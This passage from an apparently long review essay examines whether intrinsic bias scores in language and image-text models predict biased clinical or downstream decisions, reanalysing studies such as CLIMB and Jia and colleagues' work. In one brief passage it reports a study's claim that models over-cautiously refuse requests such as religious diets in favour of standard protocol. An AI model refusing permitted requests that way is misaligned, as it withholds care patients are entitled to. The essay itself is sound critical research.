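These results show that the associations remain in models that pass explicit tests, but it is harder to establish whether they affect decisions. In the preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in a single prompt and checked whether a stronger association went with a stereotyped decision. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. If GPT-4 made the stereotyped choice half the time at a score of 0, it would make it about 73 per cent of the time at a score of 1.

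This evidence is weaker because a single prompt asked for both the word list and the decision. GPT-4 had just written the list when it made the decision, and chat models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Writing the list may have influenced the decision, so the same association might matter less when the model isn't asked for a list first. Bai and colleagues also designed the decisions to match the associations, so the result is weak evidence about decisions in general.

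Word associations predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4's own embeddings predict its decisions poorly. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size, which is less encouraging for anyone using word associations to choose between models.

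GPT-4's answers were also less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. Most clinical tools also assess one patient at a time, so the associations might have less effect in those tools than in a decision about which of two patients gets a bed. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted both tests to medical topics.

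### Image-text models used without further training

CLIP models turn pictures and text into embeddings. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to its caption's, so a program can find phrases for a picture, or pictures for a phrase, by looking for the nearest embeddings. People often use these models "zero-shot", meaning without further training for the task.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared associations with search results in two CLIP models and a related model, BLIP-2. In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and white men. For each face, they calculated a variant of the WEAT score, based on how much closer the face lay to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the face, each built around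 a word whose pleasantness people had rated, and averaged the ratings. Within each group, faces with less pleasant associations also retrieved less pleasant words, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

The average over all 114 analyses was 0.83. Forty-two of the analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four sets of analyses that measured bias had averages between 0.78 and 0.91.

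A zero-shot encoder is about the most favourable case for transfer. The association score comes from the similarity between a face and some words, and the search ranks words by their similarity to the same face. No fine-tuning overwrites the association, and the input contains no symptoms or test results that could outweigh it. Some correlation is therefore almost inevitable. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation is still not trivial, because its strength varied. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it fell to 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men.

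Each correlation is also calculated across images or texts within one model, and three models are too few to show whether a higher-scoring model returns more biased results. The larger CLIP model often had higher correlations than the smaller one, but this means only that its search results followed its associations more closely. An unmodified encoder that searches a hospital's image archive would resemble this set-up, while a chatbot that reads triage notes would resemble it much less.

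Another study led by Ghate has enough models for a comparison between them, but it measures accuracy instead of biased output. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They then correlated the scores with the models' performance on a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. Each test measured which of two groups or objects a model linked more closely with pleasantness, using images, text or a mixture of the two:

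| More pleasant, according to the stereotype | Correlation with task performance |
|---|---|
| Musical instruments (over weapons) | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Flowers (over insects) | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| European Americans (over African Americans) | 0.35 with images only; mostly not significant otherwise |
| Women (over men) | −0.51 with images and pleasant or unpleasant words; −0.27 with text only |
| Young people (over old people) | Mostly not significant |

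The high correlations come from flowers and weapons, where the "bias" is close to common sense, so one would expect a model that has learned more about the world to show it. The correlations for social groups show no consistent pattern. The negative figures for gender mean that better-performing models linked pleasantness less with women and more with men. These results do not show that associations lead to biased output, because the 35 tasks did not compare results between groups.

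The study is more useful to a developer who wants to know where the associations come from. The training dataset was the strongest predictor of the scores, while architecture, model size and the amount of data had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality scored 0.61 higher, in units of effect size, than models trained on the CC12M dataset. Ghate and colleagues suggest that CC12M scored lower because its creators had replaced people's names with the word "person". The datasets also differ in other ways, so a developer would have to retrain a model with and without the names to confirm this.

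### Whether an early fix survives further training

Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa's embeddings before fine-tuning made almost no difference afterwards. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had more success with a different kind of correction in an earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They corrected RoBERTa while training it on one task, then fine-tuned it on another dataset without further correction. One method penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim", measured by how much its prediction changed when they removed the word. The other trained a second classifier to detect a sensitive attribute, such as dialect or gender, from RoBERTa's embeddings, and trained RoBERTa to make that classifier fail.

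The hate speech experiments used posts from two sites, Gab and Stormfront, and each served in turn as the first and the final dataset. The figures below add up how far the false-alarm rate for sentences containing each of many group terms differed from the overall rate, so lower figures are fairer.

| Training | Final dataset: Gab | Final dataset: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
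| Other dataset first, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, corrected during training | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Models that received the early correction ended up fairer than models trained only on the final dataset. Most of the improvement came from the extra training data, though. The correction accounted for less than a third, which was small compared with the variation between runs. Correcting the model during its final training worked much better.

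Results on other tasks were mixed. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa first to predict occupations and then to resolve pronouns. The gap between its scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 10.5 points without the early correction, 9.3 with it, and 8.0 when they skipped the occupation task. In toxic language detection, the early correction raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 78.8 to 81.2 per cent, while corrections during the final training slightly lowered it. Correcting several biases in one model gave unstable results.

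So a fix can partly survive fine-tuning, but no intrinsic score guided this one. Jin and colleagues used labelled examples from a practical task, the kind of data that intrinsic tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

A newer experiment connects the steps more directly. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked three small chat models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the options. Their intrinsic score is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers,

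$$\text{GAP} = |\hat{p}(\text{stereotyped}) - \hat{p}(\text{anti-stereotyped})|$$

where the two probabilities add up to 1. They retrained each model to close this gap while keeping its predictions on neutral text close to the original. The gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma 2 and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3.

They then fine-tuned the original and corrected models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from short written records. Across three models, three datasets and three measures of the difference between men and women, the corrected model was fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy did not change significantly. For two of the measures, the difference in the rate of positive predictions and the difference in error rates, eight of nine comparisons improved in each case, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019).

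The intrinsic score fell by 85 to 93 per cent, but the difference in error rates fell by only about 4 to 11 per cent on the income and employment data. On the small credit dataset, that difference nearly doubled for Llama, from 0.13 to 0.24. Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish a "direct or monotonic relationship" between intrinsic scores and downstream fairness. Their main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of balancing the associations from that of extra training on questions about money.

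Even so, this is stronger evidence for intrinsic tests than a correlation, because the researchers changed the associations and measured what followed. Two differences may explain why the result disagrees with Steed and colleagues' null result. The loan questions closely matched the final tasks. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the correction may have been more likely to survive.

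Sivakumar and colleagues found that users cannot reliably correct a model's bias with instructions, which gives developers more reason to fix associations early. A prompting method that first replaced gendered terms with neutral placeholders cut the smaller Llama model's average bias from about 28 per cent to 6 per cent. The method weakened the link with intrinsic bias much less in Mistral and Falcon, where the correlations remained at 0.95 and 0.93. Two methods that had the Llama model reconsider its own answers made its bias slightly worse.

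### Cheap tests and misdirected effort

Intrinsic tests need no patient records, so a developer can run them without a hospital's permission and repeat them throughout training, before any clinical tool exists. Correcting a model early can also save work. Arzaghi and colleagues point out that a developer can correct a model once and reuse it for many tasks, but has to add gender-swapped examples to the training data separately for each dataset.

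However, an easy-to-run test can misdirect effort if it measures the wrong thing. A team that spends a month lowering its score on a badly chosen word list has a month less to test the model on clinical cases. The team may also stop looking for bias after getting a low score, despite May and colleagues' warning about scores near zero.

Developers can also improve a score without improving the model. Arzaghi and colleagues tried an older method that lowers the probability of stereotyped answers without balancing them against anti-stereotyped ones. In Gemma, that probability fell from 0.81 to zero, so the model always gave the anti-stereotyped answer. Anyone counting only stereotyped answers would have considered this a complete success. Similarly, a company could train a chat model to sort Bai and colleagues' word lists evenly without changing its decisions.

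These objections are strongest when the intrinsic test replaces a clinical one, and weaker when it only determines what to examine first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives biased answers on 10 of 100 medical topics, and that its developer can write test cases for only 20. Choosing topics at random would find two of the ten on average. If the 20 topics with the strongest associations on the intrinsic test included five of the ten, the developer would find more than twice as many by testing those. This would still miss half of the biased topics, so a weak association would not be a reason to consider a topic safe.

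### Predicting harm and locating a fault

Intrinsic tests might help a developer find the data or the part of the model behind a bias they already suspect, even if the tests do not predict how biased the model's answers will be. This is a weaker claim than saying that the tests predict harm. For example, a test that ranks ten models in the wrong order might still help the developer of one of them find a skewed set of documents.

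In a medical example, Zhang and colleagues found that the model associated high blood pressure with men, which matched a skew in the hospital's discharge notes. A developer therefore knows what to correct in the training text, whether or not the score predicts how a finished diagnostic tool will treat women.

Sivakumar and colleagues looked for the source of bias in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the processing of each new one. The heads behaved similarly in the intrinsic test and in the prompted task, and a few were disproportionately biased. Adjusting the heads with the largest differences in activity partly reduced bias. The researchers describe this as an initial exploration, and it concerned pronouns and occupations rather than patients.

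Developers still need evidence from a model's outputs to locate a fault. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, the associations showed where the bias appeared but were not its main cause. A developer can confirm a suspected cause only by correcting it and running the practical task again. Bai and colleagues similarly recommend using their own test only as a "diagnostic tool" that identifies areas for further inquiry. They don't necessarily want models to score zero, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

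## Do higher intrinsic scores go with more biased or less accurate clinical output?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks involving pronouns, hate speech, hiring and loans. Few medical studies have run both intrinsic and downstream tests on the same models, and those that did seldom calculated how the two results relate. One of them published enough numbers for readers to compare the two.

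### Thirteen models with both kinds of score

*CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 open models from the Mistral and Llama families, four of them medically adapted. The intrinsic test gave each model a diagnosis followed by "is related to the name:" and recorded the probability of each of 40 names coming next. These were the five most popular baby names in New York City data for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups. The researchers used names because an explicit label such as "Black" might reveal the purpose of the test. The diagnoses came from ICD-10-CM, a standard code list with 94,739 entries at its most detailed level.

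A group's association with a diagnosis d is the average probability of the names in its list, W_g:

$$s(d,g) = \frac{1}{|W_g|}\sum_{w \in W_g} p(w \mid d)$$

The bias score, called AssocMAD, is the average distance of the groups from their mean, as a proportion of that mean:

$$\text{AssocMAD}_d = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\left|\frac{s(d,g)-\mu_d}{\mu_d}\right|$$

Here G is the set of eight groups and μ_d is their mean association with the diagnosis. With only two groups, if women's names had an average probability of 0.003 and men's 0.001, the mean would be 0.002 and the score 0.5. A score of zero means all groups have the same average probability. With eight groups, the maximum is 1.75, reached when one group's names get all the probability. The final figure is an average over diagnoses, excluding those that only one sex can have.

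The downstream test used 199 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. All the patients were white men whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. Each model read the notes and listed the patient's diagnoses. The researchers calculated recall, the percentage of the recorded diagnoses that the model found. They then changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance and measured how much recall changed. When they changed the sex, they also changed pronouns and titles such as "Mr".

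| Model | AssocMAD | Recall on original cases (%) | Change in recall when male becomes female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.20 | 34.35 | −2.74 |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 0.20 | 1.38 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.29 | 23.16 | −3.53 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 0.32 | 20.34 | −4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 34.25 | −1.05 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.41 | 32.41 | −1.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.45 | 31.02 | −0.32 |
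| Llama 3 70B | 0.49 | 47.80 | +0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.54 | 34.81 | −0.38 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.55 | 5.15 | −4.90 |
| Asclepius 7B (medical) | 0.67 | 3.35 | −2.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 26.54 | −0.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.97 | 28.66 | −0.59 |

### Correlating the two halves of CLIMB

Zhang, Hou and colleagues did not correlate the two sets of results. The correlations below are new calculations from their published figures.

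The rank correlation between AssocMAD and the absolute change in recall when a male patient became female is −0.29. Models with higher intrinsic scores therefore changed slightly less, which is the opposite of what a useful bias test should show. With only 13 models, the estimate is very rough. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.31, so there may be no relationship. But a strong positive relationship is unlikely among these models, and a hospital would need one to choose between them by intrinsic score.

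Matching the two tests more closely doesn't make AssocMAD a better predictor. The paper's version of AssocMAD that compares only the sexes has a correlation of −0.36 with the change in recall, whether or not cases involving a sex-specific diagnosis are included. For ethnicity, the correlation between the matching version and the average change across the three ethnic swaps is −0.01.

AssocMAD is no better at predicting accuracy. Its rank correlation with recall on the original cases is also −0.01. Mistral 7B v0.2 and Meditron tie for the lowest score, which is supposed to mean the least bias, but Mistral found about 34 per cent of the recorded diagnoses and Meditron found only 1.4 per cent. The most accurate model, Llama 3 70B, had a middling score of 0.49.

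Meditron, Asclepius and OpenBioLLM had recall near zero, and there is a case for leaving them out of the bias comparison. A model that finds 1.4 per cent of diagnoses cannot lose more than 1.4 percentage points, however biased it is. OpenBioLLM lost almost all of its recall when the researchers changed the patient's sex or changed his ethnicity to any of the other three groups. That looks more like a general failure of the model than prejudice against women. Without these three models, the correlation between AssocMAD and the change in recall becomes −0.75.

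The correlation of −0.75 is weak evidence. The three models were excluded after their results were known, and a different choice would have given a different number. The remaining ten models are not independent, because five belong to the Mistral family and five to the Llama family. The Llama models mostly have higher AssocMAD scores and smaller changes in recall. The correlation is −0.6 within the Mistral group and −0.1 within the Llama group. Part of the −0.75 therefore reflects a difference between the two families, which could come from anything in how their developers trained them. Zhang, Hou and colleagues also say that the swap effects were not statistically significant, so chance may have determined some of the models' ordering.

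Comparing each medical model with the general model it came from avoids the family problem. Medical training raised AssocMAD in BioMistral and OpenBioLLM and lowered it in Meditron and Asclepius. In all four, recall fell and the effect of the sex swap grew, although in Meditron the effect grew only from 0.36 to 0.54 points. The intrinsic score thus moved in the same direction as the swap effect in two of the four models, which is no better than chance.

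### What CLIMB's two measures leave out

AssocMAD may fail to predict clinical bias because it mostly measures a model's tendency to give some names a higher probability whatever the prompt says. It does not correct for this tendency, as Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score does. If a model gave women's names three times the probability of men's after every diagnosis, it would score 0.5 on a comparison of the sexes even though it linked no disease to either sex.

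The paper's results for diagnoses that only one sex can have suggest that this happened. Llama 2 7B favoured men's names for 99 per cent of male-only diagnoses and for practically all female-only ones. Llama 3 8B favoured women's names for 80 per cent of female-only diagnoses and 97 per cent of male-only ones. In all 13 models, the choice between men's and women's names depended little on whether the diagnosis was male-only or female-only. Zhang, Hou and colleagues suggest that the differences in association are small and that the models struggle to recognise these diagnoses as sex-specific. On either reading, the scores are poor evidence of which diseases a model links with which patients.

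The scores also depend on how many names the test uses. Mistral 7B v0.2 scores 0.54 with one name per group and 0.20 with five, while Meditron goes from 0.35 to 0.20, so the tie between them appears only with five names. Zhang, Hou and colleagues report that their main observations held for every number of names. But Mistral's score falls by more than half when names are added, so it partly reflects the peculiarities of individual names.

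The downstream measure can also miss bias. If changing "he" to "she" makes a model miss ten diagnoses it had found and find ten others it had missed, recall stays the same even though the model has treated the two patients quite differently. The small changes in the table could therefore hide larger ones in the lists of diagnoses. So CLIMB shows that one intrinsic score does not predict one measure of clinical bias. The result might differ if the intrinsic score were corrected for the popularity of names and compared with a count of altered diagnoses.

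### A reversed result within one model

Jia and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions are most biased where its associations are strongest, which comparisons across models cannot show. They used medical versions of the two tests that Bai and colleagues had used on GPT-4 and other chat models. They wrote 24 sets of words and decisions in six categories, on topics such as patients' race, health insurance, disability and religion. They ran these on ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3.

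On the word-association test, where the maximum is 1, the average score was 0.38. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 on patients' race, meaning it almost always assigned words like "compliant" to white patients and words like "non-compliant" to Black ones. In the decision test, about 66 per cent of valid answers followed the stereotype.

Jia and colleagues write in their abstract that "stronger implicit associations significantly predicted discriminatory choices", but the regressions in the body of the paper indicate the opposite. They had models do an association task and a matching decision task, then calculated an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that stronger associations go with more stereotyped decisions. For DeepSeek-Chat, the model in the main text, they report 0.055 for gender, 0.087 for healthcare systems and 0.166 for race. Bai and colleagues calculated the same kind of ratio for GPT-4 and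 got 2.68.

These effects are large and in the wrong direction, since higher association scores went with fewer stereotyped choices. If DeepSeek-Chat made the stereotyped choice half the time at an association score of 0, an odds ratio of 0.166 means it would do so about 14 per cent of the time at a score of 1. For gender, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Jia and colleagues say ChatGPT-4o showed a highly consistent pattern.

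The paper attributes the reversal to "safety over-correction". On this account, a strong bias triggers the model's safety training, which then forces a fair decision, while a subtler bias goes undetected. This is possible, but the paper doesn't test it. The association score also summarises the model's own answers, not a cue in the question, so the safety training would have to react to what the model had just written.

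There are at least three other explanations. One is a coding error. If the analysis reversed the scale of one of the two variables, the true odds ratios would be about 18 for gender and 6 for race, and the abstract would be right. Parts of the discussion section read as if this happened, since they describe the gender result as a direct translation of stereotypes into clinical advice. Jia and colleagues have released their analysis scripts, so someone could check.

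Another possibility is that the reversal comes from combining different topics, since each category contains between three and six sets of words and decisions. Suppose one topic had association scores around 0.9 and stereotyped decisions 40 per cent of the time, while another had scores around 0.2 and stereotyped decisions 80 per cent of the time. A regression on both together would find that stronger associations go with fewer stereotyped decisions, even if they went with more within each topic. At least one topic in the data resembles the first. On health insurance, the association score reached its maximum of 1, but ChatGPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype.

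Finally, a model that has just given one surgeon all the dominant words and the other all the timid ones may compensate by giving the second surgeon the leading role. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-4 stayed consistent with its word list, but another model could behave differently. Until we know which explanation is correct, the study cannot count as evidence that stronger associations predict more biased medical decisions.

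The category averages don't support that claim either. Socioeconomic status had the second-highest association score of the six categories (0.56) but the lowest decision score (0.12). Religion had the second-lowest association score (0.18) but the highest decision score (0.40). Decision scores here run from −1 to 1, so 0.12 means that about 56 per cent of decisions followed the stereotype, and 0.40 means that about 70 per cent did.

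Jia and colleagues think that safety training has taught models to put medical urgency before insurance, which would explain the first result. They attribute the second to over-caution, in which models treat a request such as a religious diet as sensitive and refuse it in favor of the standard protocol. The content of the questions could also explain both results, because a triage question about insurance has an obvious right answer, while a question about accommodating a religious diet is less clear-cut. If so, the pattern depends on which decisions the researchers happened to write for each category.

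### Whether calling a patient "adherent" is a clinical task

In the decision test for patients' race, the model writes short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black. It then says which is more likely to be described as "adherent" (following medical advice) and which as "resistant". ChatGPT-4o called the white patient, John, adherent and the Black patient, Marcus, resistant. It justified this by saying Marcus had "expressed distrust", a detail that was not in the question.

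This answer is disturbing, but it is hardly a clinical decision, because neither patient has symptoms, no treatment depends on the choice, and there is no correct answer. The words "adherent" and "resistant" also appear in the word-association test for the same topic, so the two tests measure nearly the same thing. The adherence question is therefore closer to an intrinsic test than a downstream one. Even a strong positive correlation between the two would mostly have shown that one association test predicts another.

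*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add assumptions about adherence or lifestyle to its explanation even when its final answer doesn't change, and that such language can shape how a clinician interprets the case. A model that drafts patient notes could therefore do harm by including these assumptions, but they don't show whether it would also recommend worse treatment.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, measured something close to both intrinsic bias and clinical output. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Clinical experts had written a neutral version of each case and versions with the same medical facts but up to 21 stigmatising phrases. In one pair, the neutral version said a patient "has not been able to consistently take his diuretics" because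 of trouble reaching the pharmacy, and the stigmatising version called him "intermittently noncompliant". The models chose a treatment and filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to the patient, with items such as how likely the patient was to ignore medical advice.

The stigmatising phrases lowered all nine models' attitude scores for all four diseases. They also pushed treatment towards less intensive options, but much less evenly. Attitude scores fell most for sickle cell disease, where treatment changed least, and treatment changed most for fibromyalgia. Gemini's attitude scores fell more than any other model's, while Qwen and DeepSeek had the largest changes in treatment. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's account reduced treatment most, and phrases that blamed the patient lowered attitude scores most.

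The same prejudice can therefore affect both a model's attitude scores and its treatment decisions without one being a good measure of the other. Ranking the nine models by attitude score would not have identified those that undertreated most. Huang and colleagues infer from the attitude scores that the model's underlying representation of the patient has deteriorated even where its treatment is fair. This goes beyond the data, because the questionnaire answers are also outputs rather than a direct measure of the representation.

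### When the direction depends on the specialty

A model's negative associations with a group also poorly predict what it will do in a particular clinic. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Llama 3 70B, assign positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender" (people whose gender matches their sex at birth). They then had the same models act as scheduling assistants and choose between one transgender and one cisgender patient for a single appointment. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

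In most word categories, the models assigned more of the negative words to "transgender", but they did not consistently favour cisgender patients when allocating appointments. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV, sexual health and mental health appointments, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate tests. These allocations followed stereotypes about who needs which clinic. A word test pairing the groups with specialties might have predicted them, but a test of pleasant and unpleasant words could not, because it would predict bias in the same direction for all eight services.

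Hirsch and colleagues didn't correlate the two tests, and seven models would have been too few for a precise estimate. When they added symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' profiles, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. This supports the argument that clinical evidence can partly override an association. It also suggests that tests with bare profiles overstate the bias that would appear with a full record.

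### Stereotyped patients and stereotyped diagnoses

Another route from association to output runs through the cases a model invents. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in a study of GPT-4 in *The Lancet Digital Health*, had the model write descriptions of typical patients with particular diseases. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, compare the results with the real proportions:

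| Disease | Women among GPT-4's patients | Women among real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 97% | about 66% |
| Sarcoidosis | 97% | about 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 96% | about 76% |

GPT-4 also linked sarcoidosis with Black patients and hepatitis B with Asian patients more strongly than the real figures justify. The associations have some basis in fact, but where a group makes up most of the real patients, the model almost always invents a patient from that group. Inventing a patient is close to an intrinsic test, since the prompt supplies only a disease. It would become a practical task if a medical school used the cases for teaching.

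Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4's clinical reasoning. *Dr. Bias* (2025) reports that they found GPT-4 over-represented stereotypes about race, ethnicity and gender when it gave diagnoses and recommended treatment. GPT-4 therefore showed bias in both its associations and its clinical output, as we would expect if intrinsic tests predict clinical bias. But results from one model can't show whether higher intrinsic scores go with more biased clinical output, and the two biases might have had separate causes.

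Ahsan and colleagues looked for a causal connection in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model whose internal workings they could alter. Like GPT-4, it generated mostly female patients for sarcoidosis (98 per cent) and multiple sclerosis (94 per cent). The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and recorded the activations (internal values) that the word "Male" produced in a middle layer. They then copied these activations into the same layer while the model processed the disease's name. When they at least doubled the copied values, every patient generated for either disease was male, and the text remained fluent.

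They then took hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with neutral ones, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting the male or female signal into the model influenced its predictions, although the text was the same. OLMo therefore uses its internal representation of gender when it makes a clinical judgement. This is better evidence of a mechanism than any correlation in this section. But the intervention is a counterfactual swap inside the model. It changes which sex the model assigns to the patient, not the association between sex and depression, so it doesn't show that a model with stronger associations would give more biased predictions.

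### Guessing the patient's sex and diagnosing the illness

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* gave the same four models both kinds of test on the same 50 sex-neutral cases. First, the researchers removed every clue to the patient's sex and made the models guess it. Next, they repeated the question but allowed the models to abstain. Finally, they stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, comparing the lists for male and female versions of each case. At the middle setting for randomness, the results were:

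| Model | Patients guessed to be female | Abstained when allowed | Cases where the male and female lists contained different diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% | 58% |

ChatGPT's results fit the defenders' case well. The model always abstained when it could, so a test that allowed abstention would have shown no bias. When forced to guess, it showed the strongest skew of the four models, and its lists of diagnoses also differed most often between the sexes.

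The other rows don't follow this pattern. Gemini's guesses were further from an even split than Claude's or DeepSeek's, yet its lists differed no more often than DeepSeek's and less often than Claude's. The rank correlation between skewed guesses and differing lists, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.32, but four models are too few for that to be meaningful. The correlation also changes with the randomness setting, from 0.63 at the lowest to 0.20 at the highest. The guesses hardly changed between settings, so this difference comes almost entirely from changes in the diagnoses.

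Comparing the study's results by specialty could be a better test. All four models guessed that every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient was female and every cardiology and urology patient was male. If associations affect diagnosis, the male and female lists should differ most in these specialties and least where the guesses were evenly split. The paper reports the differences between lists only for all 50 cases together. Its cases and code are public, so other researchers could make the comparison with little work, although many of the 44 specialties would have only one case.

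The study also doesn't show whether models with higher intrinsic scores give less accurate clinical output. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, and a list of diagnoses can change without becoming worse. They found that the models suggested about as many different diagnoses for men as for women.

### How random answers hide a relationship

The models' answers are partly random, so some differences between the male and female lists would have appeared without any change of sex. ChatGPT's lists differed in 62 per cent of cases at the lowest randomness setting and 90 per cent at the highest. Combining ten runs of each case removes some of this noise, but the researchers didn't compare two sets of runs for the same sex, so how much remains is unknown.

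Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this kind of noise directly. They repeatedly ran 16 invented cases through a clinical agent, a model that takes a series of actions such as ordering tests and prescribing. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons, although nothing had changed between runs. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

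For a yes-or-no decision, they also worked out how noise and bias combine. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the model says yes to two versions of a patient. With one run of each version, the expected proportion of cases in which the answer changes is

$$p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The first two terms are noise, and the last comes from the difference between patients. Because that difference is squared, a gap of 10 percentage points adds only one percentage point to the rate of changed answers.

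Counting changed answers can put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model recommends an opioid to 25 per cent of white patients and 5 per cent of otherwise identical Black patients. Its answers will change in 27.5 per cent of race swaps. Another model recommends the drug to half of each group, so it has no bias, but its answers will change in 50 per cent of swaps. An intrinsic test that ranked these two models correctly would appear to have ranked them backwards. Any study that correlates intrinsic scores with a simple count of changed answers risks this mistake. Comparing the recommendation rates for each group avoids it.

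Intrinsic scores can also fail to correlate with downstream bias because there is hardly any to predict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared answers to the same case using the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. In its larger experiment, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller experiment with four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. If the true gaps in such a task are close to zero, the ranking of models by bias is mostly chance, and no intrinsic score could predict it.

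The models did differ in how they treated patients overall. They gave the white male patient the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. At least one end of that range must be poor treatment, and a test of associations between groups and diseases isn't designed to detect that error.

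## Does lowering the intrinsic score make clinical predictions fairer?

A developer who uses an intrinsic benchmark to improve a model needs to know how lowering the score affects the model's clinical output. To test this, researchers need to change the model's associations, check that the intrinsic score has fallen, and then measure whether the model treats patient groups more equally on a clinical task. Arzaghi and colleagues completed the equivalent steps for predictions about income, employment and credit, but most of the medical studies skip at least one step.

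### Training a clinical BERT to hide gender

Zhang and colleagues, who had found gender differences on seven of eight medical topics in their clinical BERT, tried to remove gender from its embeddings by adversarial debiasing, which Jin and colleagues also used on RoBERTa. A second network, the adversary, learns to guess the patient's gender from BERT's embeddings while BERT learns to make it fail. In effect, BERT minimises

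$$L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{next}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

where L_words is its error in filling blanks, L_next is its error in judging whether one passage follows another, and L_gender is the adversary's error. Zhang and colleagues set the weight λ to 1. They used no labels from the clinical tasks, because they wanted a debiased model that other people could reuse for any task. They then trained classifiers for the same 57 tasks on the original and debiased embeddings:

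| Tasks with a significant gap between men and women | Original | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 9 |
| Specificity | 20 | 20 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 25 | 25 |

Zhang and colleagues judged this improvement too small for medical use. It is also uncertain, because about three of the 57 tasks would show a significant recall gap by chance, and only six of the original 13 gaps remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. The counts are also a poor measure of the gaps' size, since a gap could halve and still be significant.

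The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the number of gaps did not change. Classifiers using embeddings with no trace of gender should have flagged men and women at similar rates, so the debiased embeddings probably still contained gender information. Given one man and one woman, a new classifier could tell which was which 92 per cent of the time when trained on the original embeddings and 87 per cent of the time when trained on the debiased ones. The adversary was much smaller than BERT, so it may have missed gender information that remained. It also seems to have used only BERT's last layer, while the clinical classifiers used the last four.

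In Steed and colleagues' experiments, bias could return during fine-tuning. That can't explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because they froze BERT's weights before training the classifiers.

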